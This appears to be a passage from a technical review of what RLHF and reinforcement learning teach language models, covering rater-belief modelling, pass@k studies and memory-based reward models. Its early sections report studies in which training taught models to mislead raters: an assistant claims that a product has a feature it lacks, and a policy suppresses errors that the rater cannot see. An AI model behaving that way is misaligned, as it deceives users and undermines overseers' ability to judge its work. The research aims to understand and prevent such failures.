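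A later code review changed what we can conclude from the 2024 result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that neither question-answering reward model received the passage. Each scored only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, so it could not check the argument against the text. The policy received only about the first 480 tokens of the passage during training. A language model compared the full and shortened passages and judged 86% to 88% of the questions impossible to answer from the shortened version. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the policy answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

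The experiment therefore combined the two problems in this section. The policy lacked the information to answer correctly and the reward model lacked the information to reward correct answers, so training could improve almost nothing except persuasion. The programming task had a milder version of the problem, because the policy saw incomplete instructions in roughly a third of cases.

Chandna and colleagues reran the setting that used chatbot votes. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, switched to a newer language model, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it fell from about 52% to about 50%. When they kept the other changes but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance. Most of the improvement came from making the passage visible.

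They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two settings. The original human judgments still show that people accepted more wrong answers after training, but those judgments are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect. The lead author of the 2024 study told them that the reward model was not given the passage because real raters don't have time to check long documents. Withholding the passage is a reasonable way to imitate a rater who can't check anything, but many raters can check at least part of what they judge.

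*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides more recent evidence, with a different training signal. The researchers studied a shopping assistant whose user wanted a particular feature but could see only the prices of three products. They controlled what the assistant knew about whether the cheapest product had the feature. They compared a language model before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction rather than a human rater's careful judgment. Another language model classified what the assistant told the user.

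| What the assistant knew about the feature | Claimed the product had it, before | Claimed the product had it, after |
|---|---|---|
| Product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The association between what the assistant knew and what it claimed fell from 0.575 to 0.269, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers to a multiple-choice question. They concluded that the model had mostly become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it.

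If that is right, training changed what the model said much more than what it represented. But a multiple-choice answer is also output, so it gives only indirect evidence about the model's activations. The result also doesn't show that the model had learned to simulate users, because a general habit of telling them that the product had the feature would produce much the same table.

### Modelling the rater's beliefs

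If developers knew what a rater believed, they could interpret her approval differently. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) discusses a simulated robot hand that people trained to grasp a ball. Raters watched videos and sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it. Standard RLHF treats their approval as approval of putting the hand in front of the ball. A system that accounts for what the raters thought they saw can treat it as approval of grasping, and reward the hand for actually grasping the ball.

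The system first has to work out the true values from judgments based on mistaken or uncertain beliefs, which is possible in the NumPy example. From comparisons of the other logs, it can learn that stopping after the first installation is worth 1. Suppose a rater is 90% sure that a silent log means success, and her choices imply that she values this log at 5.5. If a success with a silent log is worth $v$, then $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9v = 5.5$, so $v$ is 6. The system can therefore infer the value of something she never saw directly, provided it knows how sure she was.

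In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant tried to suppress errors. Suppose the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely when she sees this log. If we add 100 points to the value of success with suppression and subtract 100 from the value of success without it, the average stays the same, and so do her choices. We therefore can't rule out these altered values from her choices, and a policy trained on them would suppress errors every time.

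*When Your AIs Deceive You* gives a general condition for when such ambiguities exist. Let $\Delta(s)$ be a change to the value of each trajectory. No comparison can detect the change if

$$\sum_s B(s \mid o)\,\Delta(s) = 0 \quad \text{for every observation } o$$

A change $\Delta$ counts only if it keeps each trajectory's value a sum of rewards for the states it passes through. If the only such $\Delta$ is zero everywhere, unlimited comparisons determine every trajectory's true value up to a constant. Otherwise, different reward functions fit the ratings equally well, and choosing between them requires some other basis.

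The researchers tested this approach with simulated raters in four versions of the installation examples. Standard RLHF did not find the truly best policy in any of them. A system that knew the rater's exact beliefs found it in three, including both NumPy cases. The researchers attribute the third success to luck, because the ratings in that case also fitted reward functions that would have led to other policies.

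This method assumes that developers know the probability a rater assigns to every possible explanation of what she saw, and that her choices follow the assumed formula. If no ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned values. But raters differ in what they believe, and nobody thinks through every possible history of a complicated software system.

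*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* therefore represents a belief as a list of features and how strongly the rater thinks each is present. If $b_k(o)$ is the believed strength of feature $k$ after observation $o$, and $f_k(s)$ is its actual strength, the rater's judgment and the true value use the same weights:

$$\text{judged value} = \sum_k w_k\,b_k(o), \qquad \text{true value} = \sum_k w_k\,f_k(s)$$

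A system could learn the weights from the first formula and use them in the second. Suppose a rater notices security holes in simple programs but misses them in complicated ones. Her ratings of the simple programs show how much she minds a security hole, and the system can apply the same weight to the holes she misses. If she never notices any, the system can't learn that weight from her ratings.

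Developers might not need an exact model of the rater's beliefs, as long as their model is flexible enough to *cover* the true one. The paper suggests looking for suitable features in the internal representations of large pretrained models. This remains a theoretical proposal, without experiments. It also depends on a model that already represents the facts and the rater's mistakes about them, so it uses latent features but doesn't explain how approval would create them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, object that existing belief models need beliefs specified by hand, which don't transfer to the open-ended work that AI agents do.

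Developers can also let raters see more. Because full inspection is expensive, developers could combine a few fully informed ratings with many cheaper ones. In the CUDA example, a rater who saw the assistant's commands as well as the log could tell whether it had suppressed errors, so nobody would have to guess what she believed.

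## Whether reinforcement learning creates the feature or strengthens one already there

Even a rater who sees everything can approve only of what the model actually does, so what approval can teach depends partly on what the base model already does occasionally. A policy that seems to have learned a new feature may only be using an old one more often, and researchers disagree about how common this is. Nearly all of their experiments use automatic checks of answers or programs instead of human approval, because they involve hundreds of thousands of attempts, too many for people to judge.

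### One success in a million attempts

Suppose a policy has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the useful behaviour on each attempt, and training gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for anything else. Training updates the policy after each batch of 64 attempts. The average wait for the first reward is 1,000,000/64 = 15,625 batches. There is an even chance of a reward within about 10,830 batches, and a 5% chance of still having none after 46,800. A run of 1,000 batches has a 6% chance of producing at least one reward.

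The batches before the first success teach the policy nothing. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, show why for GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common method that, like the training in TIPS, makes attempts more likely if they beat their group's average reward and less likely if they fall below it. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its *advantage* is

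$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward, $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If all 64 attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the reward doesn't change the policy. If one succeeds, its advantage is about 7.9 and each failure's is about −0.13. The first success has a large effect, but it has to happen first.

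Human comparisons avoid part of this problem because the owner can prefer one failed attempt to another. If she prefers the evening when the robot carried the milk halfway to the fridge, a reward model trained on such choices can guide the policy towards the fridge. This works only if partial successes lead to a full one. She could also compare recordings of other robots that do put the milk away. Those choices would teach the reward model about the behaviour, but the policy would still have to produce it, which the language model trained on Hamiltonian cycles never managed.

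### Telling a rare ability from a new one

To find out whether training has added an ability, researchers usually let a model try each problem many times. *Pass@k* is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If the chance of success on a problem is $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of solving it is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model with a 1% chance per attempt has a 92% chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts. In practice, researchers draw $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate the probability that a random selection of $k$ would include a correct one:

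$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

They then average this over all the problems.

Suppose reinforcement learning raises a model's pass@1, its accuracy on a single attempt. If the base model solves as many problems as the trained model when both get 256 attempts at each, training mostly made the base model's successes more frequent. If the trained model still solves more, it may have gained a new ability.

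The test can't prove that an ability is absent. A model with a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem on each attempt has only a 0.03% chance of solving it in 256 attempts. With 95% confidence, 256 failures in a row show only that the chance of success per attempt is below about 1.2%. Lucky guesses can also make a model seem to have an ability it lacks. Many of these experiments use problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the correct answer.

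### The case for amplification

The best-known evidence that reinforcement learning mainly strengthens what is already in the model comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They tested models trained on mathematics, programming and image-based problems, with answers checked automatically. In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems, rewarding only correct final answers.

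| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Accuracy on the training problems more than quadrupled, yet the trained model solved slightly fewer of them in 256 attempts than the base model did. To see how both can happen, suppose the base model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. Average accuracy rises from 11% to 45%. But the chance of solving the harder problem at least once in 256 attempts falls from 99% to 23%, because training has concentrated the policy on an approach that suits the easier one.

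The same pattern appeared in several model families. On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, one base model solved 23 with enough attempts. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. On a set of programming problems, a trained model solved 20, and its starting model solved all but one of them. Passing every test by luck is nearly impossible on these problems.

Yue and colleagues also checked whether the base models had guessed their correct answers. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school maths problems each model could solve. The base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. In another test, the base model gave the trained model's solutions about as high a probability as its own most typical ones. That test covered only two problems, so it is weak evidence that every solution the trained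 model writes was already available to the base model.

By contrast, a model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger system, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested. This is likely because the reasoning contained steps that the smaller model would rarely or never have tried.

The 450-step experiment gave reinforcement learning little chance to find very rare solutions. Each step used 128 problems with eight attempts each, which comes to about 230 attempts per problem over the run. A solution that the base model would not find in 256 attempts was therefore unlikely to turn up in training, unless practice on other problems made it more likely. The results are good evidence about training of this length, but they don't establish a limit on reinforcement learning in general.

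Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) later examined what the training had changed. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* combined a 4-billion-parameter base model with a version of it trained on automatic answer checks. At each position, they compared the two models' most likely next tokens. If these differed, they used the trained model's choice, and otherwise they let the base model continue. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens.

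| Method, on 120 AIME problems | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Same opening, base model's top choice where the two disagree | 14.7% |
| Same opening, trained model's top choice where the two disagree | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The base model could evidently carry out most of the reasoning, since it wrote 96% of the text in the combined system. But the trained model's few choices nearly doubled the average length of a response, from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, and so changed much of what the base model went on to write.

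Amplification in the simplest sense would mean making the base model's likely responses even likelier. Zhang and colleagues tested this too, with a sampling method that favours responses to which the base model assigns high probability. It raised accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points on an easier set of problems but gave no consistent improvement on AIME. The training had therefore done more than make likely responses likelier. It had changed which continuation the model produced at certain points, guided only by the reward for correct answers.

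The combined system also kept more of the base model's variety. In 256 attempts it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model, so using the base model to generate most of the text can recover some of the coverage that training removes.

### Starting from no successes

If the base model never succeeds, training on a pass-or-fail reward should stall. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested this on a search problem in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* They gave a small language model a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph, which has several branches leading out from a centre. The model had to give the path from the centre to a named endpoint, and a program rewarded it only if the whole path was correct.

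With ten branches of ten points each, the model never found a correct path in training. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed, as did three methods designed to encourage varied attempts or reward progress at intermediate steps. To estimate whether a step helped, two of these methods continue from it several times and count the successes. If every continuation fails, the estimated benefit of every step is zero, so these two methods have nothing to reward either.

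The researchers then made half of the training problems easier, with five branches of five points, and left the training method unchanged. The model learned to solve the hard problems as well. Easier problems did not always help, though:

- With two branches of five points, the model learned to explore two branches and then give an answer, which is inadequate when there are ten.
- With five branches of two points, it learned to look up the answer in the list of connections and showed no sign of backtracking on larger graphs.

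In both cases it solved the easy half of the training problems and none of the hard half. When the researchers mixed all the kinds of problem, the model learned to solve every kind, so a developer may not need to know in advance which kinds will help. Prakash and Buvanesh suggest that problems of the right difficulty teach reusable skills, such as following a branch to its end and then going back. A model with those skills needs far less luck to first solve a harder problem.

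Partial credit can provide another route. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces DELTA, a collection of programming problems grouped into families by method of solution. One group is based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about building factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. These problems use a programming language invented for the study, so no model could have seen solutions written in it before. In the family studied most closely, the program had to accept any tape containing a given sequence of colours.

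The starting model, which had 4 billion parameters and had already learned to follow instructions, solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts each. Training it on a strict pass-or-fail reward made no progress. Rewarding the share of tests that a program passed helped for about 100 steps, but fewer than 0.01% of programs passed every test. Training then continued from this partly trained model with the strict reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed all the tests. The success rate then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

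Each step used 768 programs, so even a success rate of 0.01% would have produced a complete solution about once every 13 steps. The partial credit only had to make complete solutions common enough for the strict reward to reinforce them, and did not need to teach the full method.

This is the strongest evidence here that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what its starting version could do in practice. No one showed the model a correct program or labelled the strategy it needed. The starting model's 12,800 failed attempts suggest that its average chance of success was below about 1 in 4,000, though they don't prove it was zero. With a chance that low, it makes little practical difference whether training created the ability or amplified a very rare one. The reward did contain more information than a single pass-or-fail result, because it included the share of tests passed.

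What the models learned transferred to some new problems better than others. In another set of problems, they had to write programs that simulated a bouncing ball. After training, they handled harder versions of familiar problems and combinations of features they had practised separately, such as a rotating ball in a rotating box. They did much worse when a problem needed a different kind of solution, for example when special starting conditions made the motion repeat exactly.

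Cai and colleagues instead gave models outside help in the form of a teacher's worked solutions. They repeatedly measured how many attempts a model needed for each problem, then picked 20 problems near or just beyond the limit of what it could solve in 256 attempts. The model learned from worked solutions to these before reinforcement learning resumed on a wider range of problems. After three rounds, average pass@256 across five models was 9.8 percentage points higher than before training, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Because the worked solutions showed the models intermediate steps, the gain is not evidence that rewards alone can introduce such steps. It does suggest that a few demonstrations on problems near a model's limit can introduce behavior that rewards can then strengthen.

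### Building a skill from its parts

A model may have two skills without ever having used them together. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), Cheng, Yin and colleagues studied whether reinforcement learning could combine them. They invented thousands of biographies so that a model could not already know the facts. The first skill was recalling facts from training, and the second was using new facts from a text supplied with the question. The combined task required both. For example, the text might name a company's new editor, and the model had to remember who the editor's business partner was and what that person did for a living.

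The researchers used worked examples to teach a 1.5-billion-parameter model the two skills separately. They taught another copy the combined task directly. The table shows accuracy on combined questions before any reinforcement learning.

| Worked examples used in training | Familiar patterns | New orders of familiar relations | Relations absent from the training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two skills separately | 35.2% | 28.2% | 24.1% |
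| The combined task | 90.3% | 76.3% | 18.4% |

The second model had learned the patterns in its examples but had trouble with new kinds of relation. Both models then received reinforcement learning on combined questions, with a reward of 1 for the right final answer and 0 otherwise. In one comparison using 12,800 questions, the model that knew both skills nearly doubled its accuracy at all three levels. Models that had learned only one of the skills improved much less. Models taught on a small number of combined examples also improved much less, although they had started with about the same accuracy as the model with both skills.

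Pass@k showed the same contrast. With 512 attempts each, the model with both skills still scored well above its version from before reinforcement learning. For the model taught the combined task directly, the gap had disappeared by the time each version had 32 attempts. Cheng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning creates a new skill in the first case and only strengthens an existing one in the second.

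Reinforcement learning also changed where the model made mistakes. Before it, the model with both skills typically first went wrong about 19% of the way through its reasoning, usually when it had to use the supplied text. Afterwards, its remaining errors came about 72% of the way through and mostly involved recalling a fact from training. Rewarding the final answer therefore improved an intermediate step that was not rewarded directly.

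But this model already answered between a quarter and a third of the combined questions correctly before reinforcement learning, so training had plenty of successes to reinforce. The model lacked a reliable way to join the two skills. TIPS fits the same pattern, because its models could already find many errors before their training on verdicts. Similarly, a robot that can recognise milk and read a clock might learn from approval to combine those skills, but if it couldn't read a clock, it would need to learn that first.

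### The parity of 50 bits

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) gives a theory of how pretraining can supply the missing steps. Its main example is *parity*, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. With two bits, this is the rule the robot's owner applied to the milk cartons, approving when exactly one of two things was true. With 50 bits, parity is extremely hard to learn from answers alone.

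The rule is hard to learn because changing any one bit changes the answer. Someone who knows 49 of the 50 bits still has only a 50% chance of being right. A network that has learned part of the rule therefore gets no more answers right than one that has learned none of it, so gradient descent has no partial success to build on. Memorising the answers wouldn't work either, since there are about $10^{15}$ possible strings. A small network can represent the rule, but it would need far too many examples to learn it.

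Worked solutions make the problem easy because they give the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on. Each new result depends only on the previous result and the next bit, so the network only has to learn the two-bit rule and apply it repeatedly.

The researchers trained language models on data in which a proportion $p$ of the examples contained a worked solution and the rest gave only the answer. The models learned the worked solutions and produced them about as often as they appeared in the data, and otherwise guessed. With $p = 0.25$, a model was right $0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.5 = 62.5\%$ of the time.

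However, if the same model always chose its most likely next token, its accuracy stayed at about 50%, even after millions of examples. A worked solution begins with the value of the first bit, and a bare answer happens to match that bit half the time. The probability that a response begins with the first bit is therefore

$$p + \frac{1-p}{2} = \frac{1+p}{2}$$

and the probability that such a response continues as a worked solution is

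$$\frac{p}{(1+p)/2} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

This is more than one half only if $p$ is above one third. Below that, the model is most likely to write the first bit and stop. At $p = 0.25$ it solves the problem a quarter of the time, but its most likely response is a guess.

Now add a reward that depends only on the last token. Worked solutions earn it every time, and guesses earn it half the time. If the model trains on its rewarded responses, the new proportion of worked solutions is

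$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)/2} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

The odds of a worked solution, $p/(1-p)$, double in every round. One round raises the proportion of worked solutions from 25% to 40%, and the model's most likely response is then correct. If the proportion starts at 1%, it rises to 2.0%, 3.9%, 7.5%, 13.9%, 24.4% and 39.3% in successive rounds, so six rounds are enough to make the correct response the most likely one.

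Tsilivis and colleagues proved a version of this for a simplified model and a stricter reward, which checked every step of a worked solution. In their experiments with ordinary language-model networks, a reward on the final token was usually enough. Accuracy rose quickly from chance to 100%, and the typical response grew from one token to 50. The method failed in some cases where the network had not learned enough in pretraining. If the researchers switched to reinforcement learning too early, responses could become longer without becoming accurate. When they trained a network to multiply seven-digit numbers with worked solutions in only 10% of the examples, it never learned those solutions, and reinforcement learning could not correct this.

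The reward did not directly score the intermediate parities, but the model had seen them written out in pretraining. The reward made this existing method more common. The same selection effect makes checking more common when a model trains on its own correct answers.

A program gave these rewards, but the same calculation applies to a human rater. If she misjudged 10% of answers at random, she would approve 90% of worked solutions and 50% of guesses, and the odds would grow by a factor of 1.8 per round instead of 2. A dislike of long answers would matter more. If it led her to approve fewer than half of the worked solutions while she still approved half of the guesses, training would make worked solutions rarer.

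### Directions inside base and tuned models

Pass@k measures what a model can do, but it doesn't show whether the relevant feature was in the model's activations before training. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) looked for political partisanship inside Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B before and after tuning. Meta tuned the model without reinforcement learning, using worked examples and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

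Earlier work had trained a probe to distinguish Republican from Democratic members of Congress using the tuned model's activations on their tweets. Tam took the direction from this probe and measured the base and tuned models' activations along it on 84 prompts, such as the beginning of a sentence about abortion. The base model's scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25, a spread of 1.75, while the tuned model's spread was only 0.40. The base model often completed the prompts with partisan statements, while the tuned model gave balanced summaries.

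A sparse autoencoder produced five features that Tam linked to recognisable political content, such as attacks on President Biden. Some were active in the base model on some of the 84 prompts, but all five were inactive in the tuned model on every prompt. Adding two of these features to the activations changed the base model's political statements, but the tuned model's answers stayed balanced.

Tam concludes that tuning left the partisan structure in place but disconnected it from the text. The measurements make it plausible that the structure came from pretraining, but the probe learned its direction from the tuned model. As Tam acknowledges, a high score in the base model does not necessarily mean that the base model represents partisanship in the same way. Testing this would require a separate probe trained on the base model. The disconnection also cannot be complete, because strengthening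 the whole direction changed the tuned model's political statements in earlier experiments. The evidence comes from one model and one kind of preference training, so reinforcement learning could have a different effect.

Young (2026), in *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?*, proposes how a similar process could work when a language model supplies the feedback. The model compares answers according to written principles, such as preferring the less harmful one, and then learns from its own choices. Its behaviour improves, which is puzzling because no person gives it new information about harm. Young's "latent value" hypothesis is that pretraining has already encoded human values as directions in the model's activations, but that these directions have little influence on what the model normally writes.

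In the theory, $h$ is the model's activation for a possible answer, and the answer's score is the product of $h$ with a direction $w$. If the written principles make the model judge answers along another direction, $v_c$, training changes the score from $h \cdot w$ to

$$h \cdot (w + \lambda v_c)$$

where $\lambda$ is larger when training allows the model to move further from its starting point. Suppose true safety lies along $(1, 0)$, the model originally writes according to $w = (0.1, 0.995)$, and the principles give $v_c = (0.95, 0.31)$. With $\lambda = 1$, the new direction is $(1.05, 1.305)$. After scaling to length 1, its safety component is 0.63, compared with 0.1 before training. The model has become much more sensitive to safety without gaining a new feature. Principles that pointed the other way would make it less safe by the same mechanism.

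The theory can't settle whether training creates features, because it assumes that the activations stay the same and only their influence on the output changes. Young reports no new experiment but cites a finding by Arditi and colleagues that fits this assumption. In 13 chat models, they found a single direction that controls whether the model refuses a request. Removing it stopped the models from refusing, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests. According to Young, the direction is also present in base models before any safety training.

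## Hidden states that build up over time

Reward models for chatbots normally read the whole text before scoring it. In robotics and games, however, many reward models are still memoryless, including the one in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). These models score each moment separately and add up the scores, so they can't use a hidden state that depends on earlier moments, such as how long the milk has been on the counter.

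### One score per place

Suppose a memoryless reward model gives the score $r(s,a)$ to action $a$ in state $s$. If a trajectory contains this pair $N(s,a)$ times, its total score is

$$\sum_{s,a} N(s,a)\,r(s,a)$$

The total depends on how often each thing happened but not on when, so two trajectories made of the same moments in a different order get the same total.

*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) introduces a task called Timer in which the order of steps matters. An agent moves around a square for 100 steps, and the reward model's only input is the agent's position. The agent loses 1 point for each step inside a treasure zone up to step 50 and earns 1 point for each one after that. The table ignores the few steps the agent needs to enter or leave the zone.

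| Route | True total | Total from one score per place |
|---|---|---|
| 50 steps outside, then 50 inside | +50 | $50r_{\text{out}} + 50r_{\text{in}}$ |
| 50 steps inside, then 50 outside | −50 | $50r_{\text{out}} + 50r_{\text{in}}$ |

The right-hand column is the same in both rows, whatever the two scores are. If the two routes are equally common, the best prediction for both is 0, which is wrong by 50 points each time. Comparisons would not help, because the model would always give each route a 50% chance of being preferred.

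A policy trained on these scores does badly too. If the zone scores +1 and everywhere else scores 0, the policy enters the zone immediately and stays, losing 50 points and then regaining them. If the zone scores −1, the policy never enters. Both policies end with a true total of 0, while an agent that waits until step 51 to enter gets 50.

Adding a clock to the input would solve Timer, but the developer would have to know that time mattered. A more general solution is to let the reward model learn what to remember.

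### Learning what to remember from totals

Researchers call a reward *non-Markovian* if it depends on the past as well as on the present state and action. Early and colleagues represent the relevant past as a hidden state $h$, which changes at every step:

$$h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t), \qquad G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1})$$

Here $\delta$ is the rule for updating the hidden state, $R$ is the reward for one step and $G$ is the total for the trajectory. In Timer, $h$ starts at 0 and goes up by 1 at each step, and $R$ changes sign when $h$ passes 50. The hidden state could be a fact about the world that the rater has noticed, or something about the rater, such as her mood after an earlier mistake. The mathematics is the same in both cases. The one restriction is that $h$ can't affect what happens next in the environment.

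The model has to learn $\delta$ and $R$ together, and its only label is $G$. Early and colleagues used an LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of *recurrent* network, which carries a list of numbers from one step to the next and updates it with the same rule each time. These numbers play the part of $h$. If $r'_t$ is the reward the network predicts at step $t$, the loss for one trajectory is

$$\ell = \Big(G - \sum_t r'_t\Big)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial r'_t} = -2\Big(G - \sum_k r'_k\Big)$$

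The derivative is the same for every step, so a single total doesn't show which step the network got wrong. That information comes from differences between trajectories.

Suppose the network's random starting weights make one of the numbers it carries from step to step drift from 0 to 0.1 over the 100 steps of each route in the table. Suppose also that the score inside the zone is $w$ times this number, with $w$ starting at 0. Over the 50 steps inside the zone, the number adds up to 3.75 on the late visit and 1.25 on the early one. The late visit is worth +50 and the early one −50, so training raises $w$ in proportion to $50 \times 3.75 - 50 \times 1.25 = 125$. Once $w$ is positive, training also strengthens the drift, because a bigger difference between early and late reduces the error. Later layers can then turn the gradual change into a switch near step 50. Strengthening the drift requires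 backpropagation to carry the error back through the chain of hidden states, and this signal can fade over long chains.

### Five tasks and four reward models

Early and colleagues tested this approach on five tasks. In the first four, the reward model saw only the agent's two coordinates.

| Task | What earns reward | What the model must remember |
|---|---|---|
| Timer | Being in the treasure zone after step 50, with a penalty before that | The time |
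| Moving | Being in a treasure zone that slides left and right | Where the zone is and which way it is moving |
| Key | Being in the treasure zone after visiting a key zone | Whether the agent has the key |
| Charger | Being in the treasure zone, with more reward for more time spent charging first | The charge level |
| Lunar Lander | Landing a spacecraft on a pad for 50 steps, then taking off and hovering | How long it has been on the pad |

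A program, rather than a person, calculated the exact total reward for each trajectory, which is much more informative than a choice between two clips. For each of the first four tasks, the researchers generated random movements and kept 5,000 trajectories with a wide range of outcomes. In the Key task, half of these trajectories reached the treasure with the key. The 9,762 Lunar Lander trajectories came from agents that had trained on the true reward. The researchers also limited the LSTM's memory to two numbers, which they knew was enough for every task.

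The researchers compared a memoryless baseline with three LSTMs. The first predicted the total reward from its final hidden state, so the researchers calculated each step's reward afterwards as the change in the predicted total. The second predicted a reward at each step and added them up. The third did the same but also fed the current step's features directly into the reward prediction, so the hidden state only had to carry information about the past. The table shows the mean squared errors in the Key task, averaged over ten training runs.

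| Reward model | Error in totals | Error in single rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 7.764 | 0.011 |
| LSTM, total from final state | 0.360 | 0.010 |
| LSTM, sum of rewards | 0.488 | 0.002 |
| LSTM, sum of rewards with direct input | 0.391 | 0.001 |

Taking square roots gives a typical error of about 2.8 points per trajectory for the memoryless model and 0.6 or 0.7 for the LSTMs. The LSTM that predicted totals most accurately was nearly as bad as the memoryless model at predicting single rewards, which are what a policy trains on. The memoryless model predicted totals very poorly in the other tasks too, and the LSTM with direct input was the most accurate on average.

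The researchers then plotted the two remembered numbers. In Timer, the points from the best network with direct input lay along a curve in order of time and were spread out around step 50. The network's predicted reward changed sign over two steps instead of one. In Key, the points for "has the key" and "has no key" were in separate regions. These networks started from random weights, so the feature could not have come from pretraining. The experiment is therefore unusually clear evidence that labels on whole trajectories can create a representation of something nobody labelled. The evidence concerns the reward model, which learned from exact totals, and does not show that a policy would form the same representation from its rewards.

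Even the best network for Key wrongly predicted reward when the researchers had an agent enter the treasure zone without the key and stay there. During the stay, the hidden state drifted into the region for "has the key". The training data had been selected to include many visits with the key but not visits without it. Early and colleagues suspect that the network therefore learned a shortcut, treating a long stay in the zone as a sign of having the key.

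### Agents trained on the remembered reward

When Early and colleagues trained agents on the learned rewards, they added the LSTM's hidden state to each agent's observations, which meant the agents didn't have to build their own memory. Agents that trained on the true reward but saw only the present state did poorly, so the right reward alone was not enough.

Of the three LSTMs, the one with direct input produced the best agents. In Timer and Lunar Lander, they even did better than agents that had the true reward and the true hidden state. In Lunar Lander, agents trained with any of the LSTMs eventually learned to stay on the pad, but only those trained with the direct-input LSTM reliably learned to hover. Hovering earned these agents about 200 points at best, while the other agents almost never earned any.

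The learned reward seems to have been easier to follow than the true one. It was higher in the upper half of the hovering zone, where the spacecraft was less likely to fall out of it, and it included a funnel of moderate reward leading up from the pad. Both were reconstruction errors, but they happened to help the agent.

Training was less reliable than these results suggest. Some of the Lunar Lander reward models got stuck early and never recovered, so the researchers reported prediction errors for only the best five of ten. They had also changed the networks to discourage negative rewards, because they knew this task had none.

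To imitate unreliable raters, Early and colleagues swapped labels between trajectories in the four simpler tasks. On nearly every measure, the LSTM with direct input did better than the memoryless model with perfect labels until at least 30% of the LSTM's labels were swapped. This is encouraging, but human labels differ from a program's in other ways too. The researchers point out that people label far fewer trajectories and find comparisons easier than exact scores, but their experiments didn't test either difference.

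### When the past is in the input and learning still fails

The reward model for the itch-scratching robot failed on a similar problem. A scratch counted only if the tool touched the target, pressed no harder than a set limit, and landed far enough from the previous point of contact. Tien and colleagues therefore gave the reward model the tool's position and force at both the previous and current steps. They also tried more comparisons, larger networks, error-free choices from the simulated rater, and inputs without distractors, but the robot still did not learn to scratch.

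An extra input called "scratched", which marked a successful scratch, helped. With it, the policy also stayed closer to the behaviour in the reward model's training data. The gap between the two was 8.6 with the input and 15.6 without it, on a measure where 0 means no difference.

Tien and colleagues think the model failed because the rule combines many variables, each of which matters only in certain circumstances. For example, moving the tool sideways is good if the tool is gently touching the itch but useless if it is in the air. The reward model instead relied on simpler correlations that involved a few variables and held throughout the trajectory. If they are right, the experiment provides little evidence about memory, because the reward model already had the one step of history it needed. The difficulty would have been combining the inputs, as with the two bits in the milk-carton example,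 but here the relevant inputs alone come to 19 numbers, compared with two in Early and colleagues' simpler tasks.

Memory may still have played a part. If the tool lifts off the skin and comes back, the previous contact happened more than one step ago, and the tool's last position is not the last point of contact. The "scratched" indicator would both supply this missing information and combine the variables, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Adding only the last point of contact would be a better test of memory.

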